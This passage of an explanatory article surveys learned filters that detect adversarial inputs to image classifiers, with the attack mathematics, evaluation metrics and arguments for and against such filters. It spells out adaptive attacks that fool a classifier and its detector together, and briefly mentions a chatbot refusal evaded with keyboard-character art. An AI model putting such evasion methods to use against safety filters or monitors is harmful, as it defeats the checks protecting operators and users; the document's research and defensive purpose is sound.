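# Learned realism filters as a defence against adversarial inputs

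## Adversarial inputs and the idea of filtering them out

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on labelled examples, computes a number called the loss that is high when the answers are wrong, and gradually changes the weights to reduce it. The finished network usually does well on pictures that resemble its training examples, but it is easy to fool on purpose.

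An adversarial input is one that a person or an optimisation process has designed to make a model get it wrong. Such inputs predate the current generation of neural networks, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces their use against learned spam filters back to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image networks and coined the usual name, "adversarial examples". They made barely visible changes to photographs, and AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled several of the altered pictures "ostrich".

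One proposed defence puts a second model, called a filter, in front of the unchanged classifier. The filter scores each input and rejects those that look unrealistic, manipulated or malicious.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial input

Training a network and attacking it use the same mathematics. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defences, said in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change, and each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that quantity increased slightly. A training algorithm computes the slopes for the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is called gradient descent. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the slopes for the input. The sign of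 each pixel's slope shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would make the network's answer worse, and the attacker changes the pixels accordingly.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the usual procedure as a loop. Take a natural image x with the true label y, set x₀ = x, and repeat:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · normalize( ∇L(xᵢ, y) ) )

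Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the image, and α sets the step size. The "normalize" operation gives every step the same length, and "Proj" pulls the image back whenever it has moved too far from the original. After perhaps a thousand rounds, the attacker has an image x′ close to x that the network gets wrong. This version increases the loss for the right answer, while an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer decreases the loss for that answer instead.

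A single step is sometimes enough to change a network's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet correctly labelled "panda" and moved every colour value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with high confidence. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that many small steps work better than one large one. Most later attacks use this approach.

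Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such faint changes work because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a network's score for some class is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who changes every value by a small amount ε, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by ε·m·n in total. This total can be large even when ε is tiny, because n can be in the thousands or millions. Random noise has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues found that noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size left none.

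### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a real gibbon, and the network's new answer would be correct. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to a natural input, measured by a stated distance. The two most common distances are L∞ ("L-infinity") and L2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

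A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of colour photographs, shows how the L∞ and L2 distances differ. It has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). If an attacker shifts every number by 8/255, about 3% of the range, the L∞ distance is 0.03 and the L2 distance is about 1.74. If the attacker instead turns only one black pixel white, the L2 distance is almost the same, 1.73, but the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows the faint change but not the white pixel, while an L2 budget of 1.74 allows either change. By the addition argument above, the faint change could move a weighted sum by about 96 times the average size of the weights, as much as changing one typical value by 96 times its full range.

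The perturbation budget is a proxy for whether a person would see the same thing, and real attackers have no reason to stay within it. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector for which an analysis of 4,600 uncertain cases found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using gradients. The budget also suits text poorly, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount such as 3%.

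### What a filter tests

In the two-model arrangement, every input goes to the filter first. The filter scores the input and compares the score with a threshold chosen by the operator. If the input fails, the system rejects it, and may return an error message or refer the input to a human. If it passes, the classifier labels it as usual. Purification is a similar defence in which a model rewrites each input to make it more natural before the classifier labels it, so the system doesn't need to reject any inputs.

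A realism filter tests whether an input resembles naturally occurring data. The idea goes back to the first papers on adversarial inputs. Szegedy and colleagues described these inputs as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail at points where such data rarely fall. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), includes the explanation that attacks succeed because they push an input out of the region that natural inputs occupy. If so, a model of that region could flag adversarial inputs. Such a filter can be trained on ordinary data alone, and in principle it could catch new kinds of attack.

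Other filters test whether the input resembles known attacks. The designer runs existing attacks on the training images, labels the originals "natural" and the altered copies "adversarial", and trains a second network to tell them apart. This is easier than modelling all natural images, but the filter learns only from the attacks the designer included.

A guard model checks the text going into or coming out of a language model for malicious or harmful content, such as requests for weapons instructions. Whether an input is harmful is separate from whether it is realistic. A plainly worded request for a napalm recipe is natural English, while the altered panda is harmless in content and abnormal, if at all, only in its pixel statistics. Some attacks on chatbots do look odd. NIST mentions one that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which got past a chatbot that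 refused the same word in plain spelling. Evidence that one kind of filter works is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Measuring a filter

The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the filter wrongly rejects, and the miss rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it wrongly accepts. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of ten filters, Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out that a filter with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never raises a false alarm, or worthless if it rejects many natural images. They ask designers to report, at a minimum, the share of attacks caught when the false alarm rate is 1%. At that rate, a service that receives a million ordinary images a day would still wrongly reject 10,000 of them.

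Neither rate shows how well the filter and the classifier do as a pair. For a classifier alone the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which no allowed change produces a wrong answer. With a filter in place, rejecting an altered input should count as a success as well. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives the exact condition. Let f(x) be the output of the pair, either a label or the rejection symbol ⊥, let d be the distance and ε the budget. A test input x with true label y counts as a success if

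f(x) = y, and f(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy with rejection is the share of test inputs that meet this condition. The first half of the condition prevents a filter from scoring well by rejecting everything. Such a filter has a miss rate of zero, but f(x) = ⊥ for every unaltered input, so no input meets the first half and the score is zero.

Tramèr compares published filters using a lower bound on robust accuracy with rejection, which is at least 100% minus the sum of the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. A filter with 5% false alarms and 10% misses, in front of a classifier that errs on 5% of natural images, would have a robust accuracy of at least 80%. The true figure may be higher, because the sum counts some inputs twice. The bound holds only if the miss rate is for the worst attack that the budget allows,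 but a designer can measure misses only on attacks that someone has run.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner tested their ten filters against three attackers, who differ in what they know about the filter.

- The zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that a filter exists and builds adversarial inputs against the bare classifier. Any serious filter should catch these.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of filter is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, builds inputs that beat the substitute, and tries them on the real system. They often work there too, a property that researchers call transferability.
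- The perfect-knowledge attacker has the filter's parameters as well and can run gradient descent through both models at once.

The ordering saves testers work. If the zero-knowledge attack gets through, better-informed attackers can reuse it. If the perfect-knowledge attack fails, the limited-knowledge one will too.

NIST uses a parallel set of terms for an attacker's knowledge of the whole system: white-box for full knowledge, black-box for little or none, and gray-box for anything between. It calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface ordinary users have. An attacker can estimate the gradient by sending many slightly different inputs and watching the outputs, and recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. White-box tests remain the standard in research because they approximate the worst case.

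A fixed attack is one that the attacker made without regard to the filter, or drew from a set collected beforehand. An adaptive attack targets the particular defence, so that the input fools the filter and the classifier together. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner add a condition about timing in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018): the attacker moves last, after the defender has completely specified the defence, and if the defender then changes it, the attacker gets another turn. In practice an adaptive attacker often adds a term to the quantity that gradient descent minimises. Carlini and Wagner, against one of their ten filters, minimised

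‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) )

where the first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image, ℓ is large while the classifier still avoids the attacker's chosen wrong label, ℓ₂ is large while the filter still finds the input suspicious, and c balances closeness against success.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence proposed in 2017 came with an adaptive test. By 2020 nearly all did, though a weak adaptive test can overstate a defence's strength almost as much as a fixed one. A low miss rate against fixed attacks is evidence that a filter works against attackers who do not know about it or do not bother to study it. Opinions differ on how far that evidence applies to other attackers.

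Supporters of filters argue that an input optimised to fool one model will tend to look abnormal to another, so a second model can catch it. Sceptics reply that the filter is also a learned model, and that an attacker who can fool the classifier can fool both together. Others accept that a determined attacker will get through but still want the filter as one imperfect layer among several, to make successful attacks rarer or harder.

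## The case for filters: attacked inputs look abnormal to a second model

The best-known image filters date from 2017. Their designers reasoned that a classifier is reliable only for inputs that resemble its training examples, and that attacks push inputs away from those examples.

*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2017) distinguishes interpolation, where training examples surround a new input, from extrapolation, where the input lies far from all of them. Learning algorithms do well when interpolating and badly when extrapolating, and the region of extrapolation is by far the larger. Li and Li argue that this is why adding attacked images to the training set had not solved the problem, since attackers could almost always find new images that fooled the retrained network. They preferred a system that answers only within the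 small region of interpolation and abstains everywhere else.

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, in *SafetyNet* (2017), suggest how a network's vulnerability to attack could arise. Many image networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible images into cells and computes a simple linear function within each one. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, so nearly all of them contain no training image. Training reduces the loss only on the training images, so the network's output in an empty cell can be large and arbitrary. Ordinary test images almost never land in these cells, so a network can do well on tests even if many such cells lie close to natural images. Lu and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can contain such cells. They conjecture that trained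 networks do contain them and that attacks exploit them.

Two papers argue that a successful attack must move an image out of the familiar region. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, picture natural images as a thin curved sheet, or manifold, within the larger space of all possible pixel combinations. Moving along the sheet changes what a picture shows. An attack changes the network's answer without changing what the picture shows, so they infer that it must push the image off the sheet. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue by contradiction: if attacked images followed the distribution that the classifier had learned, the classifier would label them correctly. This argument is incomplete, because classifiers also mislabel some ordinary images. Whether attacked images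 are unrealistic is an empirical question, which a later section takes up.

A company can also put most of these filters in front of a model already in use, without retraining it.

### Filters that learn from known attacks

The most direct design gives the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. Grosse and colleagues trained a classifier, attacked its training images, and then trained a new classifier on a mixture of two-thirds natural and one-third attacked images, with all the attacked images labelled "outlier". The system rejects an input whenever the outlier class gets the highest score, so it needs no separate threshold.

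On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this model rejected at least 99.8% of images altered by the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Against a saliency-map attack, which changes a few chosen pixels, it rejected 83.8% and mislabelled nearly all the rest. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On a small medical data set the model rejected few attacked inputs, but an attacker had to make changes 150% larger to mislead it. The defender has to retrain the main model, however, and avoiding that is one of the attractions of filtering. Gong, Wang and Ku avoided retraining in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017) by using a separate two-class network trained on attacked and unattacked images.

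Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, also left the trained classifier unchanged, but they attached their filter, a small network, to one of its middle layers. The filter receives the layer's activations, which are the numbers its units produce for a given image, and outputs a probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and one attacked copy of each. A middle layer worked best for most attacks, apparently because it combines abstract features with full spatial detail.

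On equal numbers of natural and attacked images, the filter's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. Human observers could see no difference between the two kinds of image. Because the test used equal numbers of each, 90% accuracy means that the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 20%, but it doesn't give either rate separately.

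The results also varied with the attack used in training. In an experiment on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs, a filter trained on the single-step attack reached 89% accuracy on that attack but 61% on DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary lies and steps towards it. Filters trained on DeepFool did well on all the other attacks. Training on strong, faint attacks generally prepared a filter for weaker ones, but not the other way round.

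SafetyNet, the design of Lu and colleagues, aims to carry over better between attacks by discarding detail. It takes a late layer of the classifier and records for each ReLU only whether its output is above or below a set level, which turns the image into a string of zeros and ones called a code. (A variant uses four levels.) A support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, then compares the code c with stored codes cᵢ from natural and attacked training images:

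f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp( −‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which group stored code i came from, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The filter accepts or rejects an input based on the sign of f. The width σ controls how close two codes must be to count as similar. With σ = 1, a stored code that differs from c in 20 places contributes a factor of e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The score is therefore almost flat except very near a stored code, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

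SafetyNet detected about as many attacked images as the network of Metzen and colleagues when the attacks were of the kind used in training, and it lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. The most informative figures come from an application called SceneProof, in which the main classifier receives a photograph and a depth map, which records how far each point is from the camera, and classifies the pair as a real scene or a fake. With filters on two layers, and a rule to reject any input that either filter flagged, the system flagged 90% of attacked fakes and 83% of attacked genuine pairs. It also flagged 19% of unattacked fakes and 13% of unattacked genuine pairs. Rejecting 13% of genuine pairs would be a serious drawback for most services, and it is far above the 1% false-positive rate at which Carlini and Wagner ask designers to report results.

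Li and Li wanted simpler evidence than a neural network would use. They first compared the activations that 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images and 4,000 attacked ones produced in a network called VGG-16. Along the directions in which the activations vary most, the two groups looked alike. Along the directions of least variation, some attacked images lay five or ten standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible for an ordinary image. A classifier that used these directions reached 99% accuracy, but Li and Li abandoned it because the directions hardly affect the network's answer, so an attacker who knew about the filter could erase the traces with little effect on the attack.

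The final design summarises the output of each convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image) by its minimum, maximum, quartiles and a measure of how unusual the values are. A cascade of support vector machines, one per layer of the network, examines these summaries. At each stage, images that look clearly normal leave the cascade and the rest go on to the next. The system flags only the images that still look suspicious after the last stage.

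Li and Li set each stage's threshold so that it kept 97% of the attacked training images for AlexNet and 98% for VGG-16. If each of AlexNet's five stages keeps 97% of the attacked images that reach it, the whole cascade keeps 0.97⁵, or about 86%. In tests on 5,000 ordinary and 2,000 attacked images, overall accuracy was 83.4% for AlexNet and 90.7% for VGG-16. The AlexNet cascade reached 97.3% on images made by an evolutionary algorithm, a kind absent from its training, but these were an easy test because they look like nothing in nature.

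Li and Li also derive where a threshold ought to sit. Let p be the probability that an input is adversarial, e the classifier's error rate on natural inputs, q its error rate on adversarial ones, and a the cost of abstaining, with a wrong answer costing 1. The system should answer when

(1 − p)·e + p·q < a

For a ten-class problem, suppose that e is 5%, that the classifier does no better than guessing on adversarial inputs (q = 90%), and that abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error. The system should then answer whenever p is below about 18%. If abstaining is half as bad as an error, the limit rises to about 53%. The right false alarm rate therefore depends on the application as well as the filter.

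Researchers still use this family of filters. *Shapes are not enough*, a 2026 particle physics paper, describes a network trained on simulated clean events and adversarial versions of them. When researchers ran it on real collisions recorded by the CMS experiment in 2012, about 80% of clean events still passed at strict thresholds, and the filter wrongly flagged the rest. This check used only clean events, so it did not test the filter against an adaptive attack.

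### Filters that learn what is normal

The other approach is to model ordinary images and reject whatever fits the model badly.

Feinman and colleagues did this with a density estimate. They used the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, written φ(x), because images of the same class tend to lie close together there. When the classifier assigns image x to class t, the filter compares x with the set Xₜ of training images from that class:

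K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over all xᵢ in Xₜ

Each training image adds almost 1 if it is very close to x and almost 0 if it is far away. A low total means x has few close neighbours in the class it supposedly belongs to. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. If σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths away the difference between dense and sparse regions.

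A small invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, so that every image is a point on a plane, and let σ = 1. Four training gibbons lie at (4, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1) and (5, 1). Pandas cluster around (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier answers "gibbon" for any point whose first coordinate is above 2.5. An attacker takes a panda at (0.5, 0.5) and moves it just over the border to (2.6, 0.5). The squared distance is now 1.4² + 0.5² = 2.21 to each of the two nearer gibbons and 2.4² + 0.5² = 6.01 to each of the two farther ones. The density is

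K = 2e^(−2.21) + 2e^(−6.01) ≈ 0.219 + 0.005 ≈ 0.22

Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 0.5 after looking at the densities of ordinary gibbon images. The filter then treats four inputs that the classifier labels "gibbon" as follows.

| Input | Position | Density | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gibbon | (4.5, 0.5) | 2.43 | Accept |
| Unusual gibbon | (3, 1.5) | 0.34 | Reject (false alarm) |
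| Panda moved just over the border | (2.6, 0.5) | 0.22 | Reject |
| Panda moved further | (3.5, 0.5) | 1.38 | Accept (miss) |

A threshold of 0.3 would let the unusual gibbon through and still stop the first panda. But no threshold stops the second panda without also rejecting the unusual gibbon, because the panda has the higher density. The filter still makes the attack harder, since reaching a density of 0.5 takes a move of about 2.4 units, compared with 2.0 to cross the border.

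Feinman and colleagues knew that density would fail for images close to the wrong class, so they added a second score from dropout. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. They left it on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the answers varied. If ŷᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, ȳ is the average list and T is the number of runs, the score is

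U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢ·ŷᵢ − ȳ·ȳ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A network that gives "90% panda, 10% gibbon" on every run scores 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. One that gives this answer on half the runs and the reverse on the other half scores 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, so the filter treats the image as suspicious.

The two scores complemented each other. One attack kept altering images long after the classifier's output had changed. On CIFAR-10 it raised the dropout score of only 4% of images but lowered the density of 99%. Feinman and colleagues combined both scores in a simple statistical model fitted on attacked training images, so the combined filter depended on known attacks even though neither score does by itself.

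They reported the result as an AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores as more suspicious than a random unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%. Over several attacks together, the combined filter reached 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The unattacked group included copies with random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the filter was not just detecting noise. But an AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose, and it does not show how many attacks the filter catches at a 1% false alarm rate.

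Other filters borrow distance scores from out-of-distribution detection, the neighbouring problem of recognising inputs of a kind absent from the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average of its supposed class, in units of the usual spread in that direction:

M(x) = √( (φ(x) − μₜ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₜ) )

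Here μₜ is the average activation for class t and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread. In the example above, the gibbons average (4.5, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. The panda just over the border is 3.8 standard deviations away, the unusual gibbon is 3.6, and the panda that moved further is 2.0. The filter rejects any input beyond a chosen distance. It doesn't need to store the training images, but it assumes that each class's activations form a single rounded cloud.

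Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from an input to its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )

The score is high when an input's nearest neighbours are almost as far away as its k-th nearest. The idea is that an attack can move an image in many directions in which natural images never vary, into a region where its neighbours are at similar distances from it.

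MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) needs neither attacked images nor the classifier's internal activations. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. An autoencoder trained only on natural images should rebuild natural images well and others badly. The filter measures the reconstruction error, the distance between the image and its rebuilt copy, and rejects the image if the error is too large. The designer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, then sets the threshold as low as that rate allows, using only a separate set of natural images.

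Small attacks leave only a small reconstruction error, so Meng and Chen added a second test. They ran the classifier on both the image and its rebuilt copy and compared the two sets of class probabilities. Rebuilding a natural image should hardly change the probabilities, but rebuilding an attacked image often changes them a lot, even when the copy is nearly identical to the original.

Images that pass both tests then go through a purification step. On MNIST, the complete system either rejected or correctly labelled more than 99% of attacked images for nine of the ten attacks that Meng and Chen tried. The attackers in this test knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters. The 99% figure includes attacked images that were correctly labelled rather than rejected, so it is not a detection rate for the filter alone.

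Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, come closest to a literal test of realism. They trained PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to every possible image. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, predicts each value from the ones before it, and multiplies the resulting probabilities. For a new image, the filter counts how many of the N training images have a probability no higher than the new one's. If that count is T, the image gets the p-value

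p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A new image that ranks above only 499 of them gets p = 500/50,001, or about 0.01. If the operator rejects every image with a p-value at or below that, about 1% of ordinary images should set off a false alarm, provided they follow the same distribution as the training images. Song and colleagues checked this condition and found that the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the distributions match.

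The attacks in the test changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. People could barely see the changes, but the probabilities PixelCNN gave the images typically fell by several orders of magnitude. PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Detection worked best against the single-step attack and its repeated version, and less well against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which make smaller changes. Random noise also lowered the probabilities, although it did the classifier little harm, so the filter would reject slightly noisy photographs too. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed that a probability threshold catches attackers who are unaware of it, but found that it fails against those who know about it.

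### Testing a batch of inputs

A filter gets little evidence from a single image but more from a group. Grosse and colleagues compared a batch of incoming images with a batch of known natural ones, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the difference between the two batches' average values of a function, using the function that makes this difference largest. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, the test reliably detected the single-step attack from 50 altered digits and the saliency-map attack from 100. It failed to detect a decision-tree attack that altered one pixel per image on average, even with 500 images. Carlini and Wagner later found that it was also ineffective against their own attack.

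Zhou, Tian and colleagues returned to this idea in *USAD* (June 2026). They argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average, while attacks leave clearer traces in the spread of the data. Their detector, USAD, therefore uses two other statistics, both calculated from the classifier's activations. The first compares the spread of the activations in the two batches. For the second, the detector adds a little random noise to each image and compares how the activations change, because attacked images often lie near a class boundary and their activations are less stable.

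To set the threshold, USAD mixes the natural reference images with the incoming ones, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the combined statistic for each split. It raises an alarm if the original split gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones. This guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% per batch, as long as ordinary incoming images follow the same distribution as the reference images. Filters that score images one at a time, such as LID, offer no comparable guarantee.

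On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4/255, USAD detected every batch of ten images from a fixed attack, while SAMMD, an earlier detector built on MMD, detected 29% of them. Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which increased the classifier's loss while reducing USAD's statistic. USAD still detected 82% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty. This is a much stronger kind of evidence than most of the 2017 designs had when they appeared, although USAD's designers created the attack themselves.

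The test reveals less than the other filters do. An alarm shows that something is wrong with a batch but not which images are responsible, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger one. An attacker can also hide among ordinary users. When 80% of a batch of fifty was clean, USAD detected a fixed attack only 35% of the time, and a single adversarial image in heavy traffic would almost certainly escape detection. Zhou and colleagues therefore present the test as a monitor that switches on other defences or calls in a person.

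### Why two models should be harder to fool than one

An adaptive attacker has to fool the classifier and the filter with the same input, and the designers gave several reasons to expect this to be hard.

Metzen and colleagues argue that inputs that fool both models are a subset, probably a small one, of those that fool the classifier. Song and colleagues trained the generative model and the classifier separately, so the two have independent parameters. They argue that a change that makes an image more probable under the generative model should therefore have little to do with a change that makes the classifier err, and that it should be difficult to achieve both at once. Lu and colleagues, and Li and Li, argue that inputs that fool both models are hard to search for, because their filters use codes, maxima and percentiles, which do not give an attacker a smooth gradient to follow.

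Meng and Chen extend the argument from two models to many. They trained several autoencoders with a loss term that penalised similarity between them, and their system, MagNet, picks one at random. An attacker who cannot predict the choice has to fool them all. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, MagNet's accuracy was zero when the attacker knew which autoencoder was in use and 80% when the attacker did not.

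Some designers also tested the claim by attacking both models together. Lu and colleagues replaced SafetyNet's sharp steps with smooth approximations so that gradient descent could work. In SceneProof, 16% of fakes then passed as genuine, compared with 10% without an attack, 26% with the filter of Metzen and colleagues, and 33% with no filter. Metzen and colleagues found that a combined attack could reduce their original filter's accuracy almost to chance. After they retrained it against such attacks, its accuracy stayed above 70%. Song and colleagues spent about ten hours attacking 100 images through the whole of PixelDefend, including its purification step, and fooled it with none of them. However, the attack mostly returned the original images unchanged because the gradients vanished on the way through, so the result is better evidence that the search failed than that no images could fool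 PixelDefend.

The set argument is sound, but the smaller set of fooling inputs may still be large enough for an attacker. The argument from directions is weaker than it looks, because if the two models respond to unrelated changes, an attacker may also be able to mislead the classifier without triggering the filter. The pair is much safer only if fooling the classifier forces the input to become abnormal, as the designers assumed. Meng and Chen still accepted that some inputs would fool the pair, because a filter and a classifier together amount to a new classifier, and such inputs exist as long as it sometimes disagrees with human judgement. They hoped only to make those inputs hard to find.

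## The case against: a filter is one more model to fool

Sceptics build their case on Meng and Chen's concession that the pair is in effect a new classifier. The argument has four steps.

1. The filter and the classifier together are one function. It takes an input and returns either one of the original labels or a rejection.
2. That function comes from finite data. Training and testing check its answers on a sample of inputs and nowhere else.
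3. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, but searches for ones that the function gets wrong.
4. The filter does not repair the classifier. Any input that passes the filter meets the same classifier, with the same errors, as before.

The pair is therefore safe only if the filter rejects every input within the attacker's reach that the classifier gets wrong.

### Attacking the pair as one classifier

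Carlini and Wagner turned the first step into a method of attack. Suppose the classifier gives each of N labels a score Z(x)ᵢ, and the filter's score D(x) is positive when it judges the input adversarial. They defined a combined classifier G with N + 1 classes:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary labels

G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class, "adversarial"

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 9, for "gibbon". If D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 13.5 and wins, so the pair rejects the image. If D(x) is −0.2, the extra class scores 7.2 and "gibbon" wins. The attacker can run an ordinary attack program on G as if it were a single network. A later section reports the results of such attacks.

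Good test results do little to rule out the errors an attacker searches for. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who follows the gradient is not searching at random.

Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that shows such hidden errors. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random test points. But its boundary was an ellipsoid that cut through the spheres along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points on them. Even a perfect realism filter would accept those points, because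 they lie exactly where the natural data lie.

Models that learn what natural data look like can also be fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a generative model that could also classify handwritten digits, and its error rate rose from 0.88% on ordinary digits to 97.5% on altered ones. They also averaged the answers of twelve separately trained networks, and an attack on the whole group caused errors on 91.1% of digits. Averaging is a weaker defence than rejecting an input when models disagree, but the result shows that adding models does not by itself remove the errors.

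### A worked example

A calculation shows how an attacker can raise the classifier's score without changing the filter's. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the attacker may raise each by up to 0.01. The classifier adds up the pixel values with a weight of +1 on every pixel, and answers "gibbon" when the total is high enough. The filter adds them with weights of +1 on some pixels and −1 on the rest, and rejects the image if the result is outside its usual range.

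| Filter's weights | Pixels the attacker raises | Change in classifier's score | Change in filter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 75% +1, 25% −1 | The 2,500 with weight −1 and 2,500 of those with weight +1 | 50 | 0 |
| All +1, like the classifier's | All 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, the increases on 2,500 positive pixels cancel those on the 2,500 negative ones. Raising any more positive pixels would change the filter's score, because no negative ones remain to offset them. In general, if a share p of the filter's weights is +1, and p is at least half, the classifier's score can change by 200(1 − p) while the filter's score stays the same.

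This weakens the argument that separately trained models should be hard to fool together. If the filter's signs were random, about 5,000 of them would be +1, typically give or take 50. With 5,050, an attacker could still move the classifier's score by 99, so a filter with unrelated weights would barely restrict the attacker.

If the filter and classifier have identical weights, every such move also changes the filter's score. But the filter receives only the finished image, not the change that produced it. If its score always equals the classifier's, it gives an altered panda with a gibbon's score the same score as a real gibbon, so any threshold that rejects the panda also rejects the gibbon.

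The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a related result for a linear classifier and a linear rule that defines the true labels. When the angle between their weights is large, adversarial inputs exist even if the classifier has a wider margin for error than the true rule. Real filters are not linear, so an attacker may not find a direction that leaves the filter's score completely unchanged.

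### Patterns that are useful but fragile

The designers of the 2017 filters thought classifiers made errors on adversarial inputs because the inputs lay far from the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the errors come instead from what the classifier learns from ordinary data.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker makes the worst allowed change δ:

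useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

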